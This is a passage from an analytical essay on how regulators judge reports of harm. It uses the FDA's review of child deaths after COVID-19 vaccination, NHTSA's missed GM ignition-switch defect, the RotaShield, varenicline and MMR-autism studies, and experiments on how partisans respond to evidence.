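Many reviewers sort cases with a scale from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, a Swedish foundation that manages the WHO's database of drug reactions. The table lists the scale's six categories. The last column shows how FDA staff used them in 2025 to sort the deaths of 96 American children after COVID-19 vaccination.

| Category | What the reviewer needs | Child deaths |
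|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; a specific, recognisable disorder that no disease or other drug can explain; a plausible response to stopping the drug and, if necessary, to restarting it | 0 |
| Probable | Reasonable timing; disease or other drugs are unlikely to be the cause; a reasonable response to stopping the drug | 2 |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but disease or other drugs could also explain the event | 5 |
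| Unlikely | Timing that makes a link improbable, and a plausible explanation in disease or other drugs | 62 |
| Conditional | The reviewer needs more data or is still examining them | 0 |
| Unassessable | Insufficient or contradictory information that nobody can add to or verify | 27 |

For most cases the reviewer asks whether the timing fits and whether something else could explain the illness. "Certain" demands more, and a death after vaccination can hardly ever qualify. A vaccine can't be withdrawn once it is in the body, and a child who has died can't be given another dose to see whether the illness returns. The reviewer would need a disorder that points to the vaccine by itself, and myocarditis doesn't, because viruses also cause it. We should therefore expect no "certain" deaths from myocarditis whether or not the vaccine killed anyone. BioSpace's *FDA's own report shows no child deaths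 definitively caused by COVID vaccination* is accurate, but the finding has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it is weak evidence either way.

### The 96 deaths

Of the 96 children, all vaccinated between 2021 and 2024, 79 had received Pfizer's vaccine and 17 Moderna's. Because health workers had to report every death after a COVID-19 vaccination, the reports were bound to include coincidental deaths. FDA medical officers do not normally judge the cause of individual VAERS reports, but this time the agency's vaccine office asked them to. The officers read the autopsies, death certificates and medical records they could get, discussed each death as a group, and consulted a paediatric cardiologist about the heart cases.

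On 28 November 2025, before staff in the FDA's vaccine division had finished their review, Vinay Prasad, then the division's director, told them that at least 10 of the children had died "after and because of" vaccination (Prasad 2025, *Deaths in children due to COVID-19 vaccines and CBER's path forward*). The staff dated their review 5 December. It stayed inside the government until May 2026, when Johnson (2026) published it with a letter to the health secretary.

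The seven children in the probable and possible categories were aged 7 to 16. All had received Pfizer's vaccine and died of heart problems, and five had myocarditis.

The youngest was a boy with no earlier illness, whose death the staff judged to be probably linked to the vaccine. He developed a fever, stomach pain and lethargy 12 days after a dose, and his heart stopped two days later. The autopsy showed myocarditis. CDC pathologists tested for the coronavirus, flu, parvovirus B19 and several other viruses and detected none, though they noted that negative tests do not rule out an infection. The staff said they reached their judgment because 12 days fell within the known risk period. That is fairly weak evidence, since most of the myocarditis cases in the Vaccine Safety Datalink began within eight days of a dose. CIDRAP also cites an English study of 5.1 million children that found no excess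 of myocarditis after vaccination at ages 5 to 11. The evidence against the vaccine is mostly the lack of another explanation.

One of the possible cases was a 13-year-old girl with asthma, who became breathless and dizzy 15 days after her first dose and died the next day. Her heart was severely inflamed. One physician on the review thought the cells in the tissue suggested an immune reaction to the vaccine. But CDC pathologists found genetic traces of parvovirus B19, a common infection that sometimes causes fatal myocarditis. Both explanations fitted the evidence, so the staff rated the case "possible".

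### Whether "possible" counts as caused

Prasad included cases rated "possible" in his count. In the memo he argued that only a randomised trial makes cause easy to assess, that reviewers of case reports have to use a subjective scale, and that everything on it from "possible" upwards is "broadly considered as related to the product". That is a sensible rule for choosing which deaths to investigate further, but it does not justify saying that people died "because of" the product, since a possible case is by definition one that something else could explain.

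In *Unpacking the FDA's Black Friday Vaccine Memo*, Ellenberg, the former head of VAERS at the FDA, points out that nobody can prove that a vaccine did not contribute to a death. Anna Durbin, a vaccine researcher at Johns Hopkins, says it would be "very unusual" to blame a vaccine when there is another possible or probable cause. House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2025) criticized the memo but misstated its wording, writing that Prasad had conceded the link was only "possible" when the memo had said "likely/probable/possible".

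In their review, finished a week after the memo, the staff warn that readers may mistake "possible" for "related". The cases they reviewed show why that would be wrong. A 15-year-old boy with severe inherited heart disease, who had recently not been taking his medicine, collapsed while playing soccer four days after his second dose. The staff classified his death as "unlikely". Read literally, the criteria for "unlikely" require both poor timing and another explanation, and four days is not poor timing, so his death could have been classified as "possible". The staff were right not to apply the criteria literally, because "possible" would then have included many more children whose deaths had an obvious cause.

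Some sudden deaths will also follow vaccination by chance. The staff cite estimates that between 0.3 and 3.6 in every 100,000 people under 35 die suddenly from heart problems each year. At those rates, between one and seven such deaths would occur in the week after any ten million doses, even if the vaccine caused none of them.

### Which way the ambiguous cases fall

Prasad called the coding "conservative", meaning that reviewers did not blame the vaccine in ambiguous cases. CIDRAP's commentary takes the opposite view, because the staff left five deaths in the possible category even though each had a documented alternative explanation.

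Two teenage boys died within days of their second vaccine doses. James Gill, the pathologist who carried out the autopsies, attributed their heart injuries to the vaccine. CDC pathologists concluded instead that the younger boy, who was 13, had died of a bacterial infection. Gill's team replied that the bacteria had grown after death, as often happens when an autopsy takes place two days later. The FDA staff thought Gill was probably right about the bacteria and rated the vaccine as a probable cause of the death.

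The CDC found parvovirus in the 16-year-old, and the autopsy had also found an artery running through the heart muscle, which is often harmless but can cause sudden death. The staff classified this death as "possible". After long disagreement, they classified the death of a 12-year-old girl with widespread myocarditis four days after her second dose as "unassessable". She had tested positive for both the coronavirus and parvovirus. Other reviewers could have called her death "possible", since the timing was reasonable and there were rival explanations.

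Kopp (2026), in *FDA Spun Autopsy Results to Downplay Covid "Vaccine" Deaths in Kids*, argues that the staff changed their verdicts to make the vaccine look safer. Kopp's evidence is that they listed ten deaths as probable or possible on 22 November but only seven on 5 December, and moved one of those seven from probable to possible. Prasad's figure of ten therefore came from the staff's preliminary count, which he announced as if it were a minimum. Some earlier counts remain in the review, where one heading still gives eight possible cases and the table of contents gives six.

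Gill told Kopp that parvovirus was a "red herring", because about half the population carries traces of it and because it damages the heart in a different pattern. Suppose half of all teenagers would test positive whatever they died of, and everyone killed by the virus would test positive. A positive test then only doubles the odds that the virus was responsible, so if the virus was an improbable cause before the test, it remains one afterwards. The staff acknowledged that the test was hard to interpret. They could have learned more about the pattern of damage by asking Gill, but he says that nobody from either agency contacted him.

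None of this shows why the three deaths changed category. An anonymous former official told Kopp that scientists had softened their first impressions under media scrutiny, and one of the review's leaders wrote that the team had worked "while being bombarded with media articles". It is also normal for a group discussion to change a verdict, since that is its purpose. Johnson (2026), who suspects the officials of playing down the risk, wrote in June that the reason for the changes "remains to be seen".

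### The deaths nobody could assess

Inside Medicine's *FDA vaccine chief's memo cited 10 pediatric Covid-19 vaccine deaths* first reported the staff's count and summarised it as zero to seven deaths, probably two to five. The upper limit of seven is correct only if the vaccine caused none of the other 89. That is a reasonable assumption for most of the 62 deaths rated unlikely to be due to the vaccine, but for the 27 rated unassessable it treats missing information as evidence that the vaccine was not the cause.

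Some of those files contain almost nothing. One report says that a 15-year-old boy had heart failure the day after vaccination and died, and gives no other details. Another is about a breast-fed baby whose mother had been vaccinated. An eight-year-old girl's death certificate names myocarditis, but she died 37 days after her dose. The contractors who follow up VAERS reports tried several times to get her autopsy report and failed.

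If the vaccine caused 80% of the probable deaths, 30% of the possible ones and 1% of the unlikely ones, it caused about four deaths. If it also caused 5% of the unassessable deaths, the total rises to about five. To reach Prasad's ten, it would have to have caused almost a quarter of the unassessable deaths. These percentages are only illustrations, because the staff warn that the categories do not correspond to any particular probabilities. But a reader who distrusts the vaccine could believe it caused almost a quarter of the unassessable deaths, while one who trusts it could believe it caused none. This is another case of partial identification, and getting the missing autopsies would narrow the range more than arguing about the definition of "possible".

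Prasad also wrote that the count was an underestimate because many deaths go unreported. That may be true, since a family or doctor may not connect a sudden death with a vaccine given two weeks earlier. But nobody has measured the reporting rate for such deaths, so there is no basis for any particular higher number.

Inside Medicine also turned the count into a risk, dividing the seven deaths by 138 million doses to get one in 19.7 million. But those doses were in packages made for children under 12, and six of the seven children were 13 or older. The calculation therefore divides mostly teenagers' deaths by doses meant for younger children, many of which may never have been used. A Korean study that CIDRAP cites is more relevant because it covered adolescents, and it recorded no deaths from myocarditis after 8.1 million Pfizer doses. If it missed none, a rate above about one death in 2.7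 million doses is unlikely, but a rate of one in ten million would be consistent with the result.

### The warning both sides wanted

The staff recommended that all the mRNA vaccines carry a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind, about myocarditis with fatal outcomes. They recommended no change to who should get the vaccines, and said they had not weighed benefits against risks.

People who disagree about nearly everything else in the case agree on the label change. CIDRAP's commentary calls it the appropriate response, and Johnson has asked the FDA why it has not happened. Both sides can support a warning without agreeing on the number of deaths, because they accept that the vaccine can, in rare cases, kill.

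The FDA has nevertheless not changed the label. The staff planned to present their recommendation at a meeting on 11 December 2025. A health department spokesman said that month that the investigation was continuing and that there was no final count. Another staff review, dated February 2026, identified three possible cases among people aged 18 to 24. In June, Johnson was still asking whether the December meeting had taken place. *COVID Coverup*, an article by the journalist Paul Thacker in the Highland County Press, reported in October that the agency had still taken no action.

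### General Motors' ignition switch

The FDA's reviewers looked for heart inflammation because they knew the vaccines could cause it. In 2007, staff at NHTSA, the car-safety regulator, had to read crash files without knowing about the fault that connected them. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General later reconstructed the events in *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015).

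In some General Motors (GM) cars, a light knock could turn the ignition key out of the "run" position. This shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and airbags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, and by June 2015 its compensation fund had accepted 114 claims for deaths and 229 for injuries.

Drivers had been describing the problem to NHTSA since 2003, when the driver of a Saturn Ion complained that the engine had cut out three times after a knee touched the keys, twice at 65 miles an hour. NHTSA's contractors filed the complaint under headlight switches. In 2005 the owner of a Chevrolet Cobalt wrote to the agency describing the same fault and explaining the cause. GM's reports to NHTSA included similar accounts from its own employees, and GM had filed one under engine cooling and another under electrical faults. These early reports came before any publicity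 about the fault, so publicity cannot explain them as it explains most of the complaints about Toyota's acceleration.

In June 2007 NHTSA received the most useful document, a Wisconsin state trooper's report on a fatal crash in a 2005 Cobalt whose airbags had not opened. The trooper had searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about Cobalts switching off while moving, three of which mentioned a knee or leg touching the key or its chain. The trooper concluded that the key had probably slipped to "accessory" and that this had stopped the airbags from opening. The car's data recorder also showed the "accessory" position.

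Two NHTSA employees read the file. One left the key position out of the written summary. The other, an airbag investigator, noted it but decided that the airbags had failed to deploy because of the long delay between the car's first and last impacts. Neither recorded the trooper's explanation. Officials later told the auditors that, at the time, they had been unsure when these airbags were supposed to deploy.

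The auditors describe uncertainty among the staff rather than a firm false belief, but the investigator did have an explanation, and it was wrong. The data recorder's reading is strong evidence of a defect to someone who knows that turning the key to "accessory" disables the airbags, but has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for anyone else. The delay between impacts would have put the crash under "unlikely" or "possible" on the WHO-UMC scale. The reviewer thus missed a real harm because of a prior, whereas critics of Prasad's memo accuse him of letting a prior lead him to count coincidences as harms.

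The agency had other chances. In November 2007 staff rejected a proposal to investigate airbag failures in the Cobalt and the Ion, and did not write down why. A senior official asked for more information, but the person assigned to follow the issue left in 2008 and nobody took over. In 2011 the Cobalt ranked second for injuries and fourth for deaths in an internal analysis of 22 models with possible airbag problems.

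Workload is part of the explanation. By 2014 a single employee was screening about 330 complaints a day, usually deciding on each within seconds, and passing on about a tenth. Most complaints named the wrong part of the car. But the trooper's report had passed this screening, and two people had read it. The auditors did not examine whether GM had told NHTSA everything it knew, so the regulator's job may have been harder than it appears from the surviving documents. The link is also much easier to see in hindsight.

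Reading each file separately made the fault harder to find. Many of the complaints were about engines cutting out, and the crash reports were about airbags that did not open, so they ended up under different headings. The trooper found the connection by searching other people's complaints for a detail from one crash. Regulators can do the same by searching all the headings for shared details, such as a knee touching the keys.

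### Testing the reviewers

We could trust a case review more if we knew how often its reviewers make mistakes. A regulator could find out by adding cases whose answers it already knows. For the vaccine deaths, it could mix in the records of unvaccinated children who had died, each with an invented vaccination date. If the panel rated about the same share of these deaths possible as it did for the vaccinated children, a rating of "possible" would be no evidence of harm. If it rated almost none of them possible, sceptics would have to take the five more seriously. The invented dates would have to fall as close to the deaths as the real ones do, because people are more likely to report a death that comes soon after a dose.

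Car regulators could run the test the other way, by adding old crash files in which the defect is now known and counting how many their staff recognise. With such a test, NHTSA's investigators would have had to explain why they missed the Cobalt defect, and the agency would have had an estimate of how many similar cases it was missing.

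## Comparing people who were exposed with people who were not

Mixing the files of unvaccinated children into a case review would show how often reviewers blame a vaccine for deaths it cannot have caused. Researchers can make a similar comparison without reviewers by counting how often an illness occurs in people who used a product and in similar people who did not. A reporting system cannot provide this comparison because it collects reports only on people who used the product and fell ill.

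### How the studies work

A *cohort study* groups people by exposure and compares how often users and non-users of a product fall ill. Researchers do this with the Vaccine Safety Datalink. Suppose 30 of 10,000 users and 40 of 40,000 non-users fall ill. The rates are 3 and 1 per 1,000, so the *relative risk*, which is the users' rate divided by the non-users' rate, is 3. The product seems to add two cases per 1,000 users.

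In a *case-control study*, researchers start with people who are ill. In the same population, they could take the 70 people who fell ill, choose 280 healthy people of similar age, and ask who had used the product. They would find 30 users among the patients and about 56 among the healthy people. The odds of having used it are 30 to 40 for the patients and 56 to 224 for the others, and dividing the first by the second gives 3 again. This design needs 350 people instead of 50,000, so researchers often use it for rare illnesses.

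Both designs can mislead if users differ from non-users in some other way that affects their health. A *randomised trial* addresses this by assigning the product at random, so that any other differences between the groups, including unmeasured ones, are due to chance. But trials are expensive and usually too small to reveal a rare harm. In trials of rotavirus vaccines before RotaShield went on sale, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had intussusception, the bowel blockage described earlier, compared with one of 4,633 who received a placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain.

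### RotaShield: the reports were right

Because of the trial results, people at least knew to look for intussusception. The package insert listed it as a possible side effect, and CDC's vaccine advisory committee asked for it to be monitored.

By 7 July 1999 VAERS had 15 reports of intussusception, a bowel blockage, in infants given rotavirus vaccine. According to CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, X-rays had confirmed all 15 cases, and 12 of the infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. Some infants develop intussusception without being vaccinated, however. From New York hospital records and an estimate of 1.5 million doses given, CDC calculated that 14 to 16 infants would have fallen ill within a week of a dose by coincidence, which is more than the 12 reported.

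CDC took them seriously because it knew that many cases go unreported, and because VAERS had received only four reports of intussusception after any other vaccine in the previous eight years. So it compared vaccinated infants with unvaccinated ones. At Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health insurer, the rate of intussusception was 2.8 times as high in the vaccinated infants, but adjusting for age reduced this to 1.9. For the week after a dose the adjusted figure was 5.7, but it depended on a single vaccinated infant, and the true ratio could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 50. Minnesota had a similar rate in the week after a dose, based on three infants.

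On 16 July CDC wrote that the data "suggest but do not establish" that the vaccine was the cause, and advised doctors to postpone vaccination until November. The rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so waiting would do little harm.

CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* gives the results of the two larger studies that followed. A case-control study in 19 states compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 who did not. Infants were 37 times as likely to have intussusception three to seven days after a first dose as unvaccinated infants were. In a cohort study of 463,277 children in health plans, the relative risk was 30. The estimates were imprecise, ranging from about 13 to 110 in the first study and 9 to 105 in the second, but even the lowest figure is far too high for coincidence. The vaccine caused about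 one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 infants vaccinated. On 22 October, four months after CDC first alerted it, the advisory committee withdrew its recommendation, and the manufacturer took the vaccine off the market.

The cohort study found that from three weeks after vaccination, vaccinated infants had the same risk of a blockage as other infants. If the vaccine had only brought forward blockages that would have happened anyway, their risk in that period would have been lower. The extra cases were therefore ones that would not otherwise have happened.

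The news also brought in more reports. By the end of 1999 VAERS had 112, all about illnesses that began before mid-August, and doctors or medical records had confirmed the diagnosis in 98. The system had only 15 reports when CDC raised the alarm, so publicity must explain much of the estimate that 47% of cases reached VAERS. The vaccine did cause harm, even though the news prompted people to send the later reports.

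The studies settled whether RotaShield caused the harm and how often, but not whether the vaccine was worth having. American doctors could prevent most severe complications of rotavirus by giving fluids, but the disease was killing about 600,000 young children a year worldwide. In CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*, the committee accepted that withdrawing its recommendation might not suit countries where the disease was more dangerous.

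### Varenicline: a trial that mostly cleared the drug

Varenicline is a drug that helps people stop smoking. After it came into use, regulators received reports of users who had become aggressive or suicidal. In 2009 the FDA put boxed warnings on varenicline and on bupropion, an antidepressant that doctors also prescribe for quitting, and required the manufacturers, Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, to run a trial.

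The reports were hard to interpret because giving up nicotine can itself cause anxiety and low mood, and because people with psychiatric disorders are two to three times as likely to smoke. Large comparisons of patients' records found no extra risk, but doctors who had heard about the danger may have given the drugs mainly to their healthier patients, which would make the drugs look safer than they were.

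The trial, known as EAGLES, removed that problem by assigning treatments at random. *Neuropsychiatric safety and efficacy of varenicline, bupropion, and nicotine patch in smokers* (Anthenelli, Benowitz and colleagues, 2016) reports that 8,144 smokers in 16 countries received varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo for 12 weeks, followed by 12 weeks without treatment. About half had a psychiatric disorder. Neither the smokers nor the staff knew who was getting which treatment, so fear of a particular drug could not affect one group more than another. According to The Carlat Report, a newsletter for psychiatrists, the researchers assessed everyone for 16 categories of psychiatric symptom. This largely removed the problem of unreported cases, because a symptom could count even if nobody suspected the drug.

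The table shows how many people in each group had a moderate or severe psychiatric event.

| Treatment | No psychiatric disorder | Psychiatric disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Varenicline | 13 of 990 (1.3%) | 67 of 1,026 (6.5%) |
| Bupropion | 22 of 989 (2.2%) | 68 of 1,017 (6.7%) |
| Nicotine patch | 25 of 1,006 (2.5%) | 53 of 1,016 (5.2%) |
| Placebo | 24 of 999 (2.4%) | 50 of 1,015 (4.9%) |

In all, 80 people had such an event on varenicline and 74 on the placebo. If those 80 had sent in reports, a case reviewer would probably have rated many of them "possible", because the timing fitted but nicotine withdrawal could also explain the event. The placebo group shows that nearly as many would have had the same trouble without the drug. Varenicline also worked better than the other treatments, so a warning that put people off it had a drawback. In December 2016 the FDA removed the boxed warning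 from both drugs.

The result is less reassuring for smokers with a psychiatric disorder. Their rate was 1.6 percentage points higher on varenicline than on placebo, with a plausible range from 0.4 points lower to 3.6 points higher. So the trial is consistent with no harm, but also with harm to about one patient in 28. Anthenelli and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is less clear for these patients and expect any added risk to be small.

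The trial also left out people whose illness had recently worsened, those with a recent alcohol or drug problem, and those at high risk of suicide, who may be the people the early reports were about. National Elf Service, a website that reviews mental health research, adds that the safety of longer use is unknown. The trial was also too small to reveal much about very rare events. If varenicline caused one user in 10,000 to die by suicide, the most likely number of such deaths among the 2,016 people who took it in the trial would be zero.

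The companies paid for the study, and six of its ten authors worked for them or for a contractor. This matters less because the companies were not free to choose the comparison. The FDA had asked for the trial and advised on its design. The main measure also combined many kinds of psychiatric event, which left less room to pick a favourable symptom afterwards.

### MMR and autism: settled for most specialists

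Researchers have tested the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism more thoroughly than almost any other claim about a vaccine. Anders Hviid and colleagues published the largest cohort study in 2019. They followed 657,461 children born in Denmark between 1999 and 2010, of whom 6,517 were diagnosed with autism. The rate of diagnosis in vaccinated children was 0.93 times the rate in unvaccinated children, with a plausible range of 0.85 to 1.02. Diagnoses did not cluster after vaccination, and the vaccine did not raise the risk among children with an autistic brother or sister. An earlier Danish study, published in 2002, followed 537,303 children born earlier and found a ratio of 0.92.

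About half of surveyed parents of autistic children believe that vaccines played a part. If MMR had caused half of the autism among vaccinated children, their autism rate would have been twice that of unvaccinated children. If it had caused even a tenth, their rate would have been about 1.11 times as high, which is well outside the Danish range.

Specialists mostly regard the question of whether childhood vaccines cause autism as closed. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, counts more than 40 high-quality studies covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, according to Michigan Public's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025). A federally funded review in 2021 found high-strength evidence that MMR does not increase the risk of autism, according to History of Vaccines' *Vaccine Injuries Are Real, Rare, and Dwarfed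 by the Diseases They Prevent* (2026).

Until November 2025, CDC's website agreed and went further, saying that studies had found no link between autism and vaccines in general. The agency then rewrote the page under Kennedy, the health secretary. As of September 2026, CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* says evidence does not support the statement that vaccines do not cause autism, on the grounds that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines cause it. It also accuses health authorities of ignoring studies that support a link.

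The CDC's website still has the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism", with an asterisk. The footnote used to explain that the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee, Bill Cassidy, a doctor who supports vaccination. In July 2026 CDC replaced that explanation with a statement that scientists "have not identified the root causes of autism". NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* reported that Cassidy then agreed to support the president's nominee to run the agency. The title refers to a study of hepatitis B vaccine in boys, which its publisher had retracted in May over "fundamental methodological flaws".

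CDC still acknowledges that federal reviews found strong evidence against a link with MMR. It objects that the evidence comes from retrospective studies, which look back at existing records, and says these "cannot prove causation". Yet CDC relied on the RotaShield cohort study, which was also retrospective, to conclude that a vaccine caused harm. Retrospective studies can mislead, whether they count for or against a vaccine.

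It also objects that the average could hide a vulnerable minority. This is partly correct. About 1% of the Danish children had autism, so a ratio of 1.02 would mean roughly one extra case in 5,000 children, and the study cannot rule out a smaller effect. But an effect that small could not explain the rise in autism diagnoses that CDC cites as a reason for suspicion.

CDC's best argument concerns other vaccines. Reviews in 2012, 2014 and 2021 found too little evidence to say whether the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough affects the risk of autism. The old statement about all vaccines therefore claimed more than direct comparisons had shown. The 2012 reviewers, from the Institute of Medicine, found one relevant study. It reported a link, but they gave it no weight because it used VAERS reports and had no unvaccinated group.

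A lack of evidence against a link is not evidence for one, and some indirect tests exist. A large Danish study found no increase in such disorders with exposure to aluminium, an ingredient of several infant vaccines. CDC points to one result in the study's supplementary tables, a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium among children born from 2007 to 2018. When researchers examine dozens of conditions in several subgroups, some results will look significant by chance. This result could justify another study, but it does not outweigh the main finding.

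The new wording also sets a test that no vaccine could pass, because a study can show that an effect is probably smaller than some amount but cannot rule out every possibility.

Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that President Trump ordered a cut in recommended childhood vaccines in August and publicly blamed the vaccines for autism, although more than a year of work under Kennedy had produced no evidence of a link.

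### Why RotaShield and varenicline were easier to settle

The RotaShield reports described one illness, which doctors could confirm with an X-ray and which mostly began within a week of a dose. In 2004, CDC gave this as a reason for its success and named autism as a harder case because it comes on slowly.

The delay matters because more cases would occur anyway over a longer period. In the five days when the risk from RotaShield was greatest, only about one unvaccinated infant in 140,000 would have had intussusception, so one extra case in 10,000 stood out clearly. If MMR caused autism at the same rate, the share of Danish children with autism would go from about 1% to 1.01%. Even a study of 657,461 children would not detect that increase, so a sceptic can always claim that there is an effect of that size.

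The claim about autism has also changed. Critics first blamed MMR, then the mercury preservative thimerosal, and later aluminium and the total number of vaccines. Each study tests only one version of the claim. Some of these versions raise reasonable questions, but studies can't settle a dispute if the predicted harm or its supposed cause changes after each result.

For RotaShield and varenicline, the people who had to act on the answer accepted the comparison. RotaShield was so new that fewer than 13% of infants in CDC's studies had received it, which left plenty of unvaccinated infants for comparison. Only about 5% of the Danish children had missed MMR, and parents who refuse a vaccine may differ from other parents in ways that affect whether their children are diagnosed with autism. Some critics want a randomised trial, but most researchers think it would be unethical to leave children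 unprotected against measles to run one. Kennedy's department has promised its own assessment of what causes autism. Helen Tager-Flusberg, a psychologist who leads a coalition of autism scientists, told Seitz and Armour that the project was "as opaque as it could possibly be". Whatever it concludes, the other side will have had no chance to agree to the method beforehand.

The makers of RotaShield and varenicline had a great deal of money at stake, but this did not by itself prevent agreement. Regulators could overrule the companies, and few parents or smokers were deeply committed to either answer. Pfizer had also settled most of the American lawsuits over varenicline in 2013, so few patients still had a claim that depended on the trial.

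In the autism dispute, some parents have believed for years that a vaccine injured their child, and thousands of families went to court over it. Campaign groups exist to press the claim. Kennedy once chaired one of them and gave the main speech at its conference in September 2026, according to PBS News' *RFK Jr. speaks at conference for anti-vaccine group he founded* (2026).

Vaccine researchers and health agencies also have reputations to protect, but RotaShield is good evidence against their critics' claim that this is why they keep finding vaccines safe. CDC's own studies led its advisers to stop recommending the vaccine, which they had recommended for every American infant. If the agency's methods could never show that a vaccine was harmful, its findings on MMR would be weak evidence that the vaccine is safe.

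Three disputes are too few to show which of these differences matters most, but myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination offers a clue. People feel as strongly about those vaccines as they do about vaccines and autism. But myocarditis is a specific illness that begins within days of vaccination, and researchers could compare its rate with the rate before the pandemic. Most people on both sides now accept that the mRNA vaccines sometimes cause it, and argue instead about how many people have died and who should be vaccinated.

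## Presenting the findings to people who already disagree

When an agency has counted the reports, reviewed the cases and compared users with non-users, many of the people who read its results will already have taken a side. Psychologists have studied this situation since the 1970s, mostly by giving the same material to people with opposite views and seeing how their opinions changed.

### Nuclear breakdowns that did no harm

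The experiments closest to a dispute over harm reports concern *near misses*, events that could have caused harm but did not. *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns* (Plous, 1991) describes three studies in which supporters and opponents of a technology read identical accounts of a near miss. When the subject was nuclear power, supporters noticed that the safeguards had worked and became more certain that it is safe, while opponents noticed that something had broken down and became more certain that it is unsafe.

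*Confirmation Bias* (Newell, 2018) describes an experiment on nuclear weapons that is probably one of these three. Students training to be military officers and student peace activists read about four serious breakdowns, including one in which a simulation led to an actual missile launch. The researchers then asked whether the accounts had changed the students' confidence that the country could manage its arsenal. Four-fifths said yes. Of those, 84% of the trainee officers had become more confident, and all of the peace activists had become less confident.

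Both groups could have been reasoning well, according to Jern and colleagues, whose chess example showed how two people can rationally draw opposite conclusions from the same board. Some people expect every complicated system to break down now and then and judge it by whether the safeguards hold, while others think a safe system should not break down in the first place.

Suppose a supporter is 80% sure that a plant is safe and an opponent is 20% sure. Both think an unsafe plant has a 50% chance of a breakdown in any year and contains only half of its breakdowns, while a safe plant contains all of them. The supporter thinks a safe plant also has a 50% chance of a breakdown in any year, but the opponent thinks the chance is 5%. Then they hear that the plant had a breakdown and contained it. The supporter thinks this was twice as likely if the plant is safe (50% against 25%), and so becomes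 89% sure that it is. The opponent thinks it was five times as likely if the plant is unsafe (25% against 5%), and so becomes only about 5% sure that it is safe.

Jern and colleagues claim only that Plous's results do not rule out this kind of reasoning, not that his readers used it. If the readers did reason this way, more stories about breakdowns would push them further apart. It would be more useful to tell them how often plants with long safe records have had breakdowns, since that is the fact they disagree about. The reporting rate has the same role for camps A and B.

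### The death penalty experiment

The best-known study of this kind is the death penalty experiment mentioned earlier, which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published in 1979. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with strong and consistent views, half in favour of the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. The students then rated how far their views had moved, on a scale from −8 to 8. On average, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against. Lord and colleagues warned that social research would "frequently fuel rather than calm the fires of debate."

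This experiment became the standard evidence for *backlash*, in which people who read evidence against their view hold it more strongly. But the students estimated how much their own views had changed, which people may not do accurately. They also all read the same mixed evidence, so they couldn't be compared with similar students who had read something else.

Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment in 2014 with 118 people recruited online and reported the results in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash* (2020). They found the same pattern, with supporters reporting that they had moved 2.6 points in favour and opponents 3.1 points against. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) had also found polarization when people reported their own change of mind. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured opinions before and after and calculated the difference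 has found that the two sides moved apart. The psychologists Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that polarization after mixed evidence is real but infrequent. The experiment that Newell describes also relied on self-reported change, so it may exaggerate how far the officers and activists moved apart.

To fix the other weakness, Guess and Coppock ran three experiments in which they randomly assigned what each person saw. The table gives the main results, using the participant numbers and death penalty estimates as corrected in the paper's *Errata*.

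| Topic | Participants | What they saw | How opinions differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 2,122, a national sample | Graphs from an invented study of state gun laws, or nothing | 62% supported stricter laws after evidence against them, 69% after no evidence and 72% after evidence for them |
| Minimum wage | 1,169, online | Videos for or against a higher minimum wage, or unrelated ones | Democrats' preferred wage rose by $1.51 or fell by $1.38; Republicans' rose by $0.80 or fell by $1.05 |
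| Death penalty | 686, online | Two studies, which could agree, conflict or find no effect | Two studies in favour, compared with two against, moved supporters 0.68 points and opponents 0.23 points towards the death penalty, on a seven-point scale |

Both sides usually moved slightly toward the evidence. Some of the shifts are small enough to be chance, including the rise from 69% to 72% and the shift among opponents of the death penalty. In the gun experiment, conducted less than two weeks after a mass shooting in Orlando, people who thought gun control unimportant moved slightly away from the evidence on one measure. That result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of subgroups tested.

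Coppock (2021) argues that people on opposite sides normally respond to the same information in the same direction and by about the same amount. His book draft, *Persuasion in Parallel*, draws on 23 experiments. If both sides move equally, the gap between them stays the same. Coppock suspects that the gap comes partly from signals about which side people's own group is on, and partly from the two sides ordinarily seeing different information.

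These results do not rule out backlash. The figures are averages, and Guess and Coppock acknowledge that a few people could move the wrong way while most move the right way. They also list some experiments that did find backlash, including a 2014 study by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues. It found that correcting a false belief about vaccines made people already wary of vaccination less willing to be vaccinated, and a second study in 2015 found the same. The effect has been harder to reproduce on political topics. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tried 36 versions of an earlier experiment on political corrections and found backlash in one.

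The results on gun laws and nuclear power are compatible because the evidence was of different kinds. A graph showing that states with strict gun laws have fewer shootings bears directly on whether strict laws work, so most people will agree which side it favours, whatever they think of the study. People who disagree about what a safe nuclear plant looks like cannot agree on which side a contained breakdown favours. A raw count of harm reports is more like the breakdown, because its meaning depends on the reporting rate. A comparison of vaccinated and unvaccinated infants is more like the graph. An agency that wants both sides to change their views in the same direction should present the comparison first where there is one, although nobody seems to have tested this directly with harm reports.

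### Telling motivated reasoning from ordinary updating

*Motivated reasoning* means interpreting evidence to reach the conclusion one wants. The strongest version of this idea predicts that people become surer of their view whatever the evidence shows.

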